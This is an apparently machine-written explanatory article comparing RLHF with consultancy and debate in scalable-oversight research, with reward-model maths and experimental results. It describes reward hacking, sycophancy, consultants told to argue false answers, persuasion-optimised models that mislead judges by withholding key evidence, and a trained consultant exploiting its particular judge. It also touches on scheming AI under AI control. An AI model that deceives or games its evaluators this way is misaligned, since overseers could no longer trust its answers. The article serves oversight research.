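# Is reinforcement learning from human feedback a form of single-advocate consultancy?

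## Background: training on human preferences, consultancy and debate

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model using people's judgements of its output. Developers apply it to language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, after those models have learned to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. People read the model's answers and indicate which they prefer, and RLHF then makes similar answers more likely.

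Training on human preferences is meant for goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to video games and simulated robots, including a backflip task. It is unclear how to write an equation for a good backflip, but people can watch two clips, each a second or two long, and pick the better one. The researchers built their training signal from these choices. A helpful answer to a question is similarly hard to define.

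Training on human preferences depends heavily on the person who does the judging. Researchers who study oversight (how people can supervise AI systems that may know more than they do) have compared that person to the judge in consultancy, an experimental set-up in which the judge hears from a single unreliable expert and nobody on the other side. Whether the comparison is fair depends on the details of the training loop and of the experiment.

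### The training loop

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as canonical. The model first learns by imitation, training on roughly 10,000 examples of questions with good answers until it answers questions instead of merely continuing the text. Training on people's preferences begins after this step.

Suppose a tenant pastes a forty-page lease into a chat assistant and asks whether the landlord may keep the deposit to pay for repainting. The paint has faded over five years and the walls are otherwise fine. Clause 12 makes the tenant pay for repainting, but clause 31, many pages later, exempts ordinary wear, so the right answer is no.

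First, the model being trained writes answers to a question. Researchers call this model the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. The policy samples its words with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Here, one answer is a confident yes that quotes clause 12, and another is a no that cites clause 31.

Next, a person called the *rater* judges the output. The rater may give a single answer a score or a thumbs-up, or choose between two answers. Christiano and colleagues asked for choices because people found comparisons easier to give than absolute scores in some domains. Their raters could also mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare, and the researchers dropped the pairs that raters couldn't compare.

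Training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so developers fit a *reward model*: a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a number, meant to stand in for the rater's opinion. To get from choices to numbers they usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ on question $x$:

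$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess players' Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings predicts who wins. The developer fits the reward model by making the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ for each pair, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected.

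The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question changes no probability, so a score only shows how an answer compares with other answers, and no particular score means "true" or even "acceptable". Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater responds at random, since people make mistakes even on easy comparisons. This assumption accounts for scattered errors but not for errors that raters share. If most raters stop reading at clause 12, the reward model will give higher scores to answers that quote clause 12.

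In the last step the developer trains the policy against the reward model. The policy gets a question and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. As reinforcement learning goes this is a stripped-down case, Lambert points out: the whole answer counts as one action with one score, and it has no influence on which question comes next. The standard objective is

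$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this stage. The first part is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting point; $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. In practice developers fold the penalty into the score of each answer, which becomes $r(x,y) - \beta\,(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$, in the form that *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives. If the policy has become ten times as likely to write a certain answer as the starting model was, and $\beta$ is 0.1, that answer loses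 about 0.23 points.

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human preferences. It was trained on comparisons between answers that the starting model wrote, so its scores for very different answers are extrapolations. A policy strongly optimized for the score can end up producing answers that the reward model overrates. This is one form of *reward hacking*, which means gaining reward by exploiting the mistakes of a judge or reward model instead of doing the task better. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the starting model to raise its score, including by reward hacking.

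The objective has no term for whether an answer is correct. Correctness raises the reward only to the extent that it influenced the raters or that the reward model learned a feature correlated with it.

Developers have changed this recipe in several ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with a language model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, regard it as a natural development for a previous-generation model to judge the training of its successor, which would make the judge weaker than the policy. Developers also no longer rely only on preference training after the text-prediction stage. For mathematics and code, they increasingly use rewards from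 a program that checks the result, instead of a rater's opinion. The comparison with consultancy concerns the many tasks for which no such check exists.

### When the judge knows less than the expert

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a person can contribute to the training. People can demonstrate some tasks. Others, such as a backflip, they cannot perform but can judge on sight. In a third group, people cannot tell a good result from a bad one even when they see it, because the behaviour is too complicated or the flaw too subtle. Preference training was built for tasks that people can judge. The lease question is near the limit of what raters can judge, since a rater could settle it in a free afternoon but might well fail to with ten minutes and thirty other questions to get through.

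*Scalable oversight* is the search for ways to supervise systems across this gap. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) describe the party under supervision as an expert who has access to the truth but may not report it accurately. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) say that if developers continue to train systems on human feedback, that feedback has to stay accurate even when the systems match and then pass human experts.

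Experimenters cannot wait for such systems, so they create the gap artificially. They take questions with known answers and put the judge at a disadvantage. Michael and colleagues asked about science-fiction stories that the experts had read and the judges had not. Other studies have a weaker language model judge a stronger one, so the gap is in ability and both may see the same material. The experimenters then count how often the judge reaches the right answer under different rules of conversation.

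### Consultancy

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for measuring how much an opponent contributes to debate. The judge sees a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and talks to one expert, the consultant. The experimenter randomly assigns the consultant one of the answers to defend, with even odds, so this version is called *assigned consultancy*. The judge and consultant then take turns, and the judge may ask questions and decides when to stop.

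Suppose the judge cannot read the lease and the consultant is randomly assigned to defend "yes". The consultant quotes clause 12 word for word. When the judge asks whether there are exceptions, the consultant truthfully replies that clause 12 lists none, but does not mention clause 31. If assigned "no", the same consultant would have opened with clause 31.

The expert's side is drawn at even odds so that the judge starts at fifty-fifty. If the expert were free to choose, the judge could agree simply because experts are usually right. The drawback is that the expert must argue for a falsehood half the time, which Michael and colleagues accepted deliberately because they wanted a worst-case version of RLHF.

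In *open consultancy*, the consultant defends the answer it has picked rather than one assigned at random. The name comes from Fabien Roger's 2024 post *Open consultancy*, about AI systems that might be scheming against their overseers. Roger argued that letting such systems choose their side can work, so long as developers train them to produce answers and justifications that are as convincing as possible. For this condition, Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study reused its assigned consultancies, keeping those in which the assigned side matched the answer the consultant model gave when asked directly.

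In the lease example, an open consultant that overlooked clause 31 will argue for "yes" even though nobody told it to mislead. How often the judge hears an argument for a wrong answer now depends on how often the consultant is wrong. This may be rare, but the judge gets no warning when it happens, and it is likely to happen on the hard questions.

The simplest version is *opening-only consultancy*, in which the judge sees only the question and the proposed answer. Here the judge would read the assistant's "yes", with any explanation the answer included, and mark it right or wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) define it this way in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and regard it as the closest match to the usual practice of having a language model score answers for training. Full consultancy adds a speech defending the same answer.

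According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), consultancy also occurs outside laboratories and training runs, whenever a person decides whether to accept one model's answer in everyday use.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate, the older protocol, in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. Two agents receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's. During training, the two agents can be copies of one model. After training, the developer can skip the debate and just take the answer.

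In the lease case, one debater argues for "yes" and quotes clause 12. The other quotes clause 31, which exempts ordinary wear, such as paint that fades in five years. If the first debater replies that there were holes in the plaster, the second can ask for the line in the inspection report that mentions them. The judge still has not read the lease, but now someone who has read it gains by bringing up the clause that the first expert left out.

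Michael and colleagues score each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally assigns to that debater's answer. A debater whose answer ends at 90% scores −0.15, and the opponent, at 10%, scores −3.32. Under this rule, honest and dishonest debaters alike score higher the more the judge believes them, so any advantage for the truth has to come from the argument itself. Irving and colleagues rest their case on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

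They also offer an analogy from the theory of computation, which shows what the second agent adds. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm $H$ that returns yes or no. With one agent, the system can establish any claim $q$ for which

$$\exists x.\; H(q,x) = 1$$

that is, for which there is some piece of evidence $x$ that makes the judge say yes. Irving and colleagues match this case with ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning. A debate of two turns changes the condition to

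$$\exists x\; \forall y.\; H(q,x,y) = 1$$

so that the evidence has to survive every possible reply $y$. Each further turn adds another quantifier, and with enough turns a limited judge could in principle settle far harder questions than it could by checking evidence from one agent (in technical terms, all of PSPACE instead of NP).

Irving and colleagues stress that this is only an analogy, and people are not reliable algorithms. If the judge makes mistakes, a misleading quotation can be an $x$ that makes the judge say yes to a false claim. The "for all $y$" condition rules out such cases only if the opponent finds the damaging reply and the judge sees its force. An opponent who also missed clause 31 would not help the tenant.

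Later experimenters have loosened the rules of debate. In the *open debate* of Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, one debater argues for the answer it would have chosen and the other must oppose it. Elasky and colleagues replace the second debater with a *critic*, a model that comments on another model's answer to help a judge or rater. Their critic may agree with that answer.

RLHF as described above resembles consultancy in that it trains one model for one party's approval, but it is less clear how much follows from the resemblance. Does it extend to what a rater knows, what a rater can ask, and what the policy gains by persuading? If so, do the weaknesses of consultancy predict the faults of trained assistants, in particular *sycophancy* (telling people what they already believe or want to hear at the expense of accuracy) and *convincing errors* (wrong answers that a rater accepts as right)?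 Raters also often see two answers side by side, or read a critic's comments before they decide. Does either of these put the same kind of pressure on a false answer as an opponent would?

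## What the rater and the consultancy judge have in common, and where they differ

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a "worst-case variant" of RLHF. In both set-ups, one non-expert deals with one expert and cannot simply take the expert's word. This matters most when the non-expert can't tell true answers from false ones, because reward then goes to answers that seem right, and training on it produces a model that sounds truthful whether or not it is.

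For Michael and colleagues, the worst case concerns how the expert behaves. RLHF might produce misleading answers as a by-product, and they cite sycophancy as an early example. They expect such behaviour to become more common and harder to detect as models argue better and know more. In consultancy, by contrast, the experimenters tell the expert to mislead.

Other researchers also describe consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, but use the term differently. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues say consultancy simulates a version of RLHF in which human feedback cannot distinguish correct from incorrect answers, so the worst case is a limitation of the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model, rather than just prompting it, to persuade a judge with no opponent present. They also call this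 a worst-case variant of RLHF, but elsewhere describe it as a simplified version of RLHF's oversight process.

A simplified version of RLHF should leave out details but still give roughly the right answer, whereas a worst case should give a lower bound, so that a rater does at least as well as the consultancy judge did. Consultancy would give that bound only if every difference between the two set-ups made the judge's job harder than the rater's, and several of them make it easier.

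### Where the two set-ups part

The most obvious difference is that the expert in assigned consultancy is told to defend a wrong answer half of the time. A good assistant is wrong much less often, so consultancy is the harsher test, at least in how many falsehoods the judge has to face.

Each falsehood may be easier to catch in consultancy, though. The 19 participants in the experiments of Michael and colleagues served as both experts and judges, so they knew how often consultants lied and what lying involved. In feedback sessions they advised one another to press for a lot of evidence, and not to believe a consultant just because it engaged with the judge's questions. A rater who has watched an assistant get most things right has less reason to be so suspicious. Language models may also be poor at lying on instruction. Kenton and colleagues point out that the developers of their consultant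 models had already trained them for honesty, among other qualities, which may have hampered them when they had to defend a wrong answer. An assistant that has overlooked clause 31 has nothing to conceal, so its answer won't show the signs of a bad liar.

Unlike an ordinary rater, who marks a finished answer, a consultancy judge can ask questions, losing a few points for each round. Participants in the study by Michael and colleagues found several uses for these questions, such as asking the consultant to extend a particular quotation, or arguing for the opposite answer to see how the consultant tried to disprove it. These methods could fail, because a dishonest consultant could reply that the story contained no evidence for the other side, but in some sessions careful questioning drew out the decisive passage.

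It is unclear how much being able to ask questions helps the judge. Arnesen and colleagues left judge questions out. Elasky and colleagues dropped them after preliminary runs showed no significant effect on accuracy, and when Kenton and colleagues cut their exchanges from three rounds to one, accuracy did not change significantly. But all three groups used language models as judges, and a model may be a poor interrogator, so their results don't show how much a patient human rater would gain from asking questions.

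The judge and the rater also differ in their access to the source and the time they have to check it. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, the judge saw only the passages of the story that the expert chose to quote, which the software certified as verbatim. A rater usually has the whole lease but too little time. Having the source helps if the answer points to a clause that the rater can look up in a minute, but it helps less if the mistake is an omission. The story questions illustrate how a reader can have the source and still lack the time to use it well. The experimenters drew them from a set in which most annotators with 45 seconds' access to the story had answered wrongly, while annotators with unlimited time had answered correctly.

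Then there is the matter of advocacy. An assistant's answer is usually its own case, with no separate speech in its defence. Elasky and colleagues deal with this difference by arranging their protocols as a ladder, on which each step gives the same weak judge more to work with:

| Protocol | What the judge model has to go on |
|---|---|
| Direct question answering | The question alone, which the judge must solve itself |
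| Opening-only consultancy | The question and the proposed answer |
| Full consultancy | The question, the answer and the proposer's speeches defending it |
| Debate | All of this, plus a critic's verdict on the answer and its speeches |

Direct question answering shows only how hard the task is for the judge, since there is no answer to assess. Since Elasky and colleagues match the bare model rater of RLAIF to opening-only consultancy, full consultancy would overstate how much persuasion a rater faces. (Whether the critic on the top step improves the judge's verdicts is a separate matter, which depends on the critic.)

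This difference is smaller than it looks. A reply to the tenant would normally include a reason and a quotation, much as a consultant's opening speech does. The reward applies to the whole text, so if raters favour a confident tone or a well-chosen quotation, training will produce more of both. An assistant can therefore move from opening-only consultancy towards the full version without anyone changing the protocol.

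The format of the question also makes the consultancy judge's task easier than the rater's. The judge knows that one of two given answers is right, while a rater who scores a three-paragraph summary of the lease has no list of the errors it might contain.

### The reward model in between

A consultant addresses the judge who will decide, while in RLHF a reward model trained on the rater's judgments scores the policy's outputs. Michael and colleagues note that the reward model, unlike their judge, is not interactive and sees only a single turn.

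A reward model fitted to the raters' judgements can be more accurate than the raters. It pools many judgements, so one rater's lapse has little effect. Roger also says in *Open consultancy* that the reward model may have learned the true answer from its pre-training text or from answers in its fine-tuning data. It could then score the right answer higher even where the raters didn't know it. In the lease example, a reward model that had learned enough tenancy law might favour the "no" even though the raters stopped reading at clause 12. But Roger adds that this cannot happen in the setting scalable oversight is meant for, where people don't know the answers.

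A model in the rater's place can also be worse than the judge in a consultancy experiment, because experimenters correct their judges. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, acting as the judge, sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half of the time. They attributed this to sycophancy in the judge, which a one-sided consultant could exploit. They then fine-tuned the model on human judgements from earlier experiments so that its confidence would match the even odds. A developer who uses an unadjusted model as the rater would be training on verdicts that still have the original bias towards the consultant.

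### What the person is asked, and what they already think

The consultancy judge's only job is to find the correct answer. Michael and colleagues used a scoring rule under which judges do best, on average, by reporting an honest probability. They showed judges the correct answer after each session and ranked them on a leaderboard. Preference raters typically answer a looser question, such as which of two replies is better. They may weigh tone, length and usefulness along with accuracy, and on the questions that matter here, nobody can show them the right answer afterwards.

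The rater's position is worse for accuracy than the consultancy judge's because the rater also weighs other qualities, and may knowingly prefer a clear answer with a small mistake to a muddled one without it. Roger counts these other criteria as a difference between RLHF and consultancy, since reward models usually score for more than how convincing an answer is. The criteria weaken the pressure to persuade, but they also weaken whatever pressure there was to be right.

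Some of the difference reflects what people want from an assistant rather than error. In the experiments, the correct answer was the option that the question's writer had marked. Michael and colleagues observe that a deployed system would have to resolve an ambiguous question according to the user's situation, values and goals. The tenant may mainly want to know whether a dispute is worth the trouble, and that question has no answer marked in advance.

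People who rate answers about medicine, politics or their own essays start with opinions, which consultancy experiments were designed to exclude. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judges' probabilities were between 45% and 55% before they heard any argument. A correct prior opinion protects a rater from a bad argument, but if the opinion is wrong, the policy can easily win approval by agreeing with it. An expert can't do this with a judge who starts with no view.

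*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested judges who already held mainstream or sceptical beliefs. The judges assessed factual claims with help from either one AI adviser or two opposed ones. The opposed advisers raised accuracy by 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs but by only 4.7% for sceptical judges, who had initially misjudged the claims. How much a protocol helps therefore depends on the judge's prior beliefs, and results from neutral judges may not carry over to raters with opinions.

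Some of these differences favor the rater and others favor the judge, so "worst-case" is best read as describing the consultant's instructions. It doesn't guarantee that real raters will do better than the judges in the experiments.

### Assigned or open: the dispute over the fair baseline

The order to lie has drawn the most criticism because it affects how useful consultancy is as a comparison. Kenton and colleagues concede that it probably makes assigned consultancy a weak baseline for debate. Elasky and colleagues make the same complaint about "forced false advocacy" and use open consultancy as their main baseline instead.

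Roger's case for open consultancy is about training. Let $c_c$ be how convincing the judge would find the expert's best argument for the correct answer, and $c_i$ the same for the incorrect one. Suppose the expert knows both numbers and earns more reward the more it convinces the judge. If $c_c > c_i$, it earns the most reward by choosing the correct side, even if it would rather mislead the judge. After training, the developer can use the side the expert picks as the final answer, without asking the judge. In an appendix to *Open consultancy*, Roger argues that ordinary RLHF is already almost this protocol. When a question calls for a justification, an answer that the reward model scores highly will mostly be one that it finds convincing.

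A very small advantage for the truth can be enough to make the expert argue for the correct side. In one of Roger's toy models, the two scores are mostly noise, with a slightly higher average for the correct side. If the averages are 0.1 and −0.1 and each score has a standard deviation of 1, the correct argument wins a single head-to-head comparison only about 56% of the time. But an expert that cannot predict the noise gets the highest expected score by arguing for the correct side every time, so its choice is more reliable than any one verdict. RLHF could benefit in the same way, since training averages over many ratings. However, if the averages are reversed on some class of questions, the expert will choose the wrong side every time for the same reason.

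Akbir Khan, who works on debate, replied under the post that nothing in consultancy guarantees $c_c > c_i$. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who heard only one of them might accept it. In a debate, the judge has to choose between them, so the two sides' chances of winning, $d_c$ and $d_i$, sum to 1. In consultancy, $c_c$ and $c_i$ need not sum to 1, and both can be high. Khan therefore rejected the idea that an argument is equally convincing in every protocol. Roger's toy model relies on that idea, because it assumes that neither argument's score changes when the two are presented side by side.

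Khan was willing to accept open consultancy as a better baseline for AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are trying to subvert their overseers. He thought the difficulty in control comes from scheming and a limited budget for audits, whereas in scalable oversight it comes from the judge's lack of expertise, which is when a false argument is most likely to pass. He preferred assigned consultancy for questions where false arguments are more convincing than true ones, because a scheming expert free to choose which side to argue would exploit every such question. Roger replied that debate probably does work better for very capable systems, but that it is an empirical question when this starts to matter and on which tasks.

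In the comments on *Open consultancy*, one of the researchers behind the original experiments defended the even odds. The researcher argued that a judge who deferred to an RLHF-trained model that is right 90% of the time would score 90% without supervising it, so comparing that score with a debate's would show little about the supervision. The researcher had never meant assigned consultancy as a practical way to answer questions, and thought open consultancy should be compared with open debate.

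The experiments described using Roger's term don't quite test his proposal. Kenton and colleagues did not train their consultant, so their version shows what happens when an expert argues for its own mistakes. Roger's claim is about which answer an expert would choose after being rewarded for a long time for being convincing, which is closer to the question about RLHF.

### Accuracy and incentive

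A little algebra shows what each side of the dispute is measuring. Let the judge accept right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, and let the expert be right with probability $q$. The judge decides correctly by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one:

$$\text{accuracy} = qa + (1-q)(1-b)$$

The expert's reward depends on something else. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection earns 0, its expected reward is

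$$qa + (1-q)b = b + q(a-b)$$

so becoming right more often pays at a rate of $a-b$. This difference is the incentive to be right, and it does not depend on $q$.

The human consultancies run by Michael and colleagues can be used to estimate $a$ and $b$ roughly. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, so $b = 0.40$. Overall accuracy was 74% across 96 sessions. If half of those sessions had an honest consultant, $a$ was about 0.88, since $0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 0.74$. These values are only illustrative, because with about 48 sessions of each kind, $b$ could easily be off by 14 percentage points in either direction.

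If the same judge hears an expert who is right 90% of the time, the judge's accuracy rises to $0.9 \times 0.88 + 0.1 \times 0.60$, or about 0.85. The judge is no better at telling right from wrong, and the incentive is still 0.48. A judge who always trusted this expert would have an accuracy of 0.90. With these values of $a$ and $b$, listening critically is more accurate than blind trust only when the expert is right less than five times in six.

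At $q = 0.5$, accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)$. Accuracy in assigned consultancy is therefore a rescaled measure of the training incentive, which is a good reason to keep the even odds, even though they are artificial. Accuracy in open consultancy depends on both the judge's discernment and how often the expert is right, so it is a better measure of how often a user would reach a correct verdict but a worse measure of what training would reward.

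The judge's accuracy and the expert's incentive to be right can move in opposite directions. With the 90% expert, a judge who accepts everything ($a = b = 1$) is right 90% of the time and beats the more careful judge, but gives the expert no incentive to be right. A developer who chose raters by their accuracy on a mostly reliable assistant would choose the credulous rater. Roger saw the same danger in a judge who learns to trust the open consultant completely, because the consultant then gets the maximum reward every time and training stops. His remedy was to have the judge score each argument as if the side had been assigned at random.

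$a$ and $b$ vary, though the argument so far treats them as constants. People check an expert's answers less carefully as the expert proves reliable, and a capable expert's remaining mistakes fall on the hard questions. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, the consultants picked the right answer on 88% of questions that came with a source text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. The judges were about as convinced when the consultant had picked wrongly as when it had picked correctly, which would put $a-b$ near zero. That difference isn't quite the incentive that training would supply, because the right and wrong answers came from different questions. The training incentive depends on whether the judge would have been more willing to accept the right answer on a question that the consultant got wrong.

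## How a lone persuasive expert affects a judge's accuracy

In 2023 and 2024, four groups of researchers measured how often judges reached the right answer with a lone expert. Three of them used the same kind of question, about science-fiction stories that the expert could read and the judge could not. Michael and colleagues began with people as experts and judges. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as the experts and made them more and more persuasive. Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to persuade. Guessing would score 50% in all of these experiments:

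| Experiment | Expert | Judge | Accuracy with a lone consultant | Accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | A language model | 54% | 76% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, at several stages of training | GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned | 68% | 77% |

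The fourth group, Kenton and colleagues in their 2024 study, tried nine different tasks, most of which hid nothing from the judge.

### Skilled liars and a clumsy one

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions. Human experts argued in 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and GPT-4 argued in 87 debates and 76 consultancies. All the judges were human. Twelve of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team, so the human experts had practice in defending a bad case. A debater's speech could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotation. Both limits were twice as high for consultants, so that judges could receive the same amount of text per round in either protocol.

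When the experts were human, judges were ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. If the two protocols were equally good, a gap that large would occur about one time in 25. The conditions also weren't perfectly matched, because the team added consultancy only in June 2023, four months into collecting data.

Judges in consultancy saw more evidence than judges in debate but were less accurate. Consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, against 3.5% in debates, and the sessions took 4 rounds instead of 2.7. Michael and colleagues think this is because a claim in a debate becomes more believable if the opponent fails to refute it, whereas a consultant has to back every claim with quotations. Judges' stated confidence also differed more from their actual accuracy in consultancy, by 17 points on average compared with 11 in debate. After the penalty for extra rounds, the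 average consultancy judge scored worse than if they had tossed a coin at the start.

Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. To find out how, the researchers read the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged the causes, often more than one per session. In 52% of these sessions, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 24%, the consultant played to a false intuition of the judge's, and in only 8% the consultant won the judge over with rhetoric or style. These percentages are rough because they come from about 25 sessions, but failure to get the key evidence was clearly the most common problem.

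Suppose a judge asks a consultant whether anything in a lease limits clause 12. A dishonest consultant can say "no" even though clause 31 limits it, and an honest consultant whose lease has no clause 31 would give the same answer, so the judge can't tell from the answer which consultant is honest. Participants said that this kind of uncertainty made consultancies considerably harder to judge than debates.

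The results were different with GPT-4. Judges were about equally accurate in debate and consultancy, and they were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied badly enough to give itself away. A judge could catch it in a contradiction, or get it to argue compellingly for the other side, and conclude that it had been told to lie. When GPT-4 was honest, there was no lie to catch, so the judge stayed suspicious. GPT-4 also presented evidence poorly. It quoted less than half as densely as people did, and 26% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 2% for human consultants.

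In the previous section's notation, judges accepted GPT-4's right answers at a rate of $a = 0.74$ and its wrong ones at $b = 0.13$. Its incentive to be right, $a-b$, was 0.61, compared with about 0.48 for the human consultants. So a consultant that lies badly has more to gain from being right, even though its honest arguments are less convincing.

Michael and colleagues thought that honesty training might also have made GPT-4 worse at lying, and that a better prompt might have drawn out more skill. Their result covers only one model in 2023, and the deceiver in the next experiment was more capable.

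### Selecting for persuasion

Khan and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to make their experts more persuasive without training them. For each turn, the expert model wrote N versions of its argument, and a second model, which had not seen the story, picked the most convincing one. Like RLHF, this method selects text by approval and doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. The strongest experts used GPT-4-Turbo and the best of 16 versions.

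These consultants could mislead people. In the final test, 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, and the judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Their accuracy in consultancy was low because of the sessions where the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues had seen the reverse with GPT-4. Weaker consultants, built on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, were much less persuasive to human judges.

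Debate beat consultancy whether or not the human judge asked the questions. In one condition the judge questioned the experts, and in the other the judge only read a transcript in which GPT-4-Turbo had questioned the consultant.

With model judges, Khan and colleagues could test many more experts and see how accuracy changed with persuasiveness. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but accuracy fell as consultants won the judge over more often. Selection for persuasiveness helped consultants more when they argued for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues argue that this is because RLHF had already made these models good at defending correct answers, so the main room for improvement was in deception.

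Julian Michael later raised a problem with this result in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The model judge was too easy to exploit, he said, since it believed the consultant something like 90% of the time. A little algebra shows how much this matters. If the consultant argues each side equally often, the judge's approval rate is $w = (a+b)/2$ and its accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(a-b)$. Since $a$ cannot exceed 1,

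$$\text{accuracy} \le \tfrac{3}{2} - w$$

A judge who sides with the consultant 90% of the time can therefore be right at most 60% of the time, whatever the consultant says. At 100% approval, accuracy must be 50%, and Khan and colleagues added that endpoint when they fitted a line to their data. Part of the fall in accuracy would therefore happen with any judge who comes close to trusting the consultant completely. High approval also helps to explain why selection favoured the wrong side, because a judge who already accepts nearly every right answer can accept few more.

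The downward trend is real for that judge, but its steepness says little about how fast a more sceptical judge would lose accuracy.

Taking the majority of several verdicts from the same model didn't help in consultancy either. Khan and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy there by up to half a point, though it raised accuracy in debate by 4 points. Combining verdicts from different people raised accuracy in both protocols. A plausible reason is that people make different mistakes, while repeated samples from one model share a bias towards the consultant.

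Human judges again erred mainly because they were missing evidence. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to extract key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In another 14%, the judge went along with the consultant even though it offered nothing plausible.

Khan and colleagues also varied what the experts could show a model judge. In both debate and consultancy, judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations from the story, less accurate when they also saw the experts' arguments, and least accurate when they saw only the arguments.

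### Training a model to persuade

Best-of-N sampling leaves the model unchanged. Arnesen and colleagues instead trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, which is much closer to RLHF. The reward was the judge's confidence in the answer the model was assigned. They had first corrected the judge's bias, so their experiment tests whether Khan and colleagues' result came only from a credulous judge.

Before this training, the judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time. Afterwards it did so about half the time, but its accuracy did not improve. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters in the same way. The debaters became more persuasive too, and the judge's accuracy with them rose by 4 percentage points.

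The approval and accuracy figures give rough values for $a$ and $b$. Accuracy averaged 68% over training, so $a-b$ was about 0.36. At 36% approval, $a$ is 0.54 and $b$ is 0.18. At 50% approval, $a$ is 0.68 and $b$ is 0.32. On these estimates, training raised the judge's acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 14 points, and by the end the judge accepted wrong answers almost twice as often as at the start.

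A more charitable reading is that the judge may have been too sceptical of a model unlike those it had learned from, since a consultant who is right half the time should be believed about half the time. Arnesen and colleagues suspect something similar. Even so, the judge's trust increased equally whether the consultant was right or wrong, so the consultant earned its higher reward without helping the judge.

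The change in the consultant's writing fits this. By the end of training, the consultant quoted 70% fewer words from the story, although that trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. The trained debaters nearly doubled the amount they quoted.

Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, a judge they had not fine-tuned. The correlation between success with the original judge and success with GPT-4o was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. The consultant seems to have partly learned what worked on its training judge in particular. Training against an opponent may reduce this. But rebuttal did not account for all of debate's advantage, since a judge who read separately written cases for both answers did nearly as well as one who read a debate.

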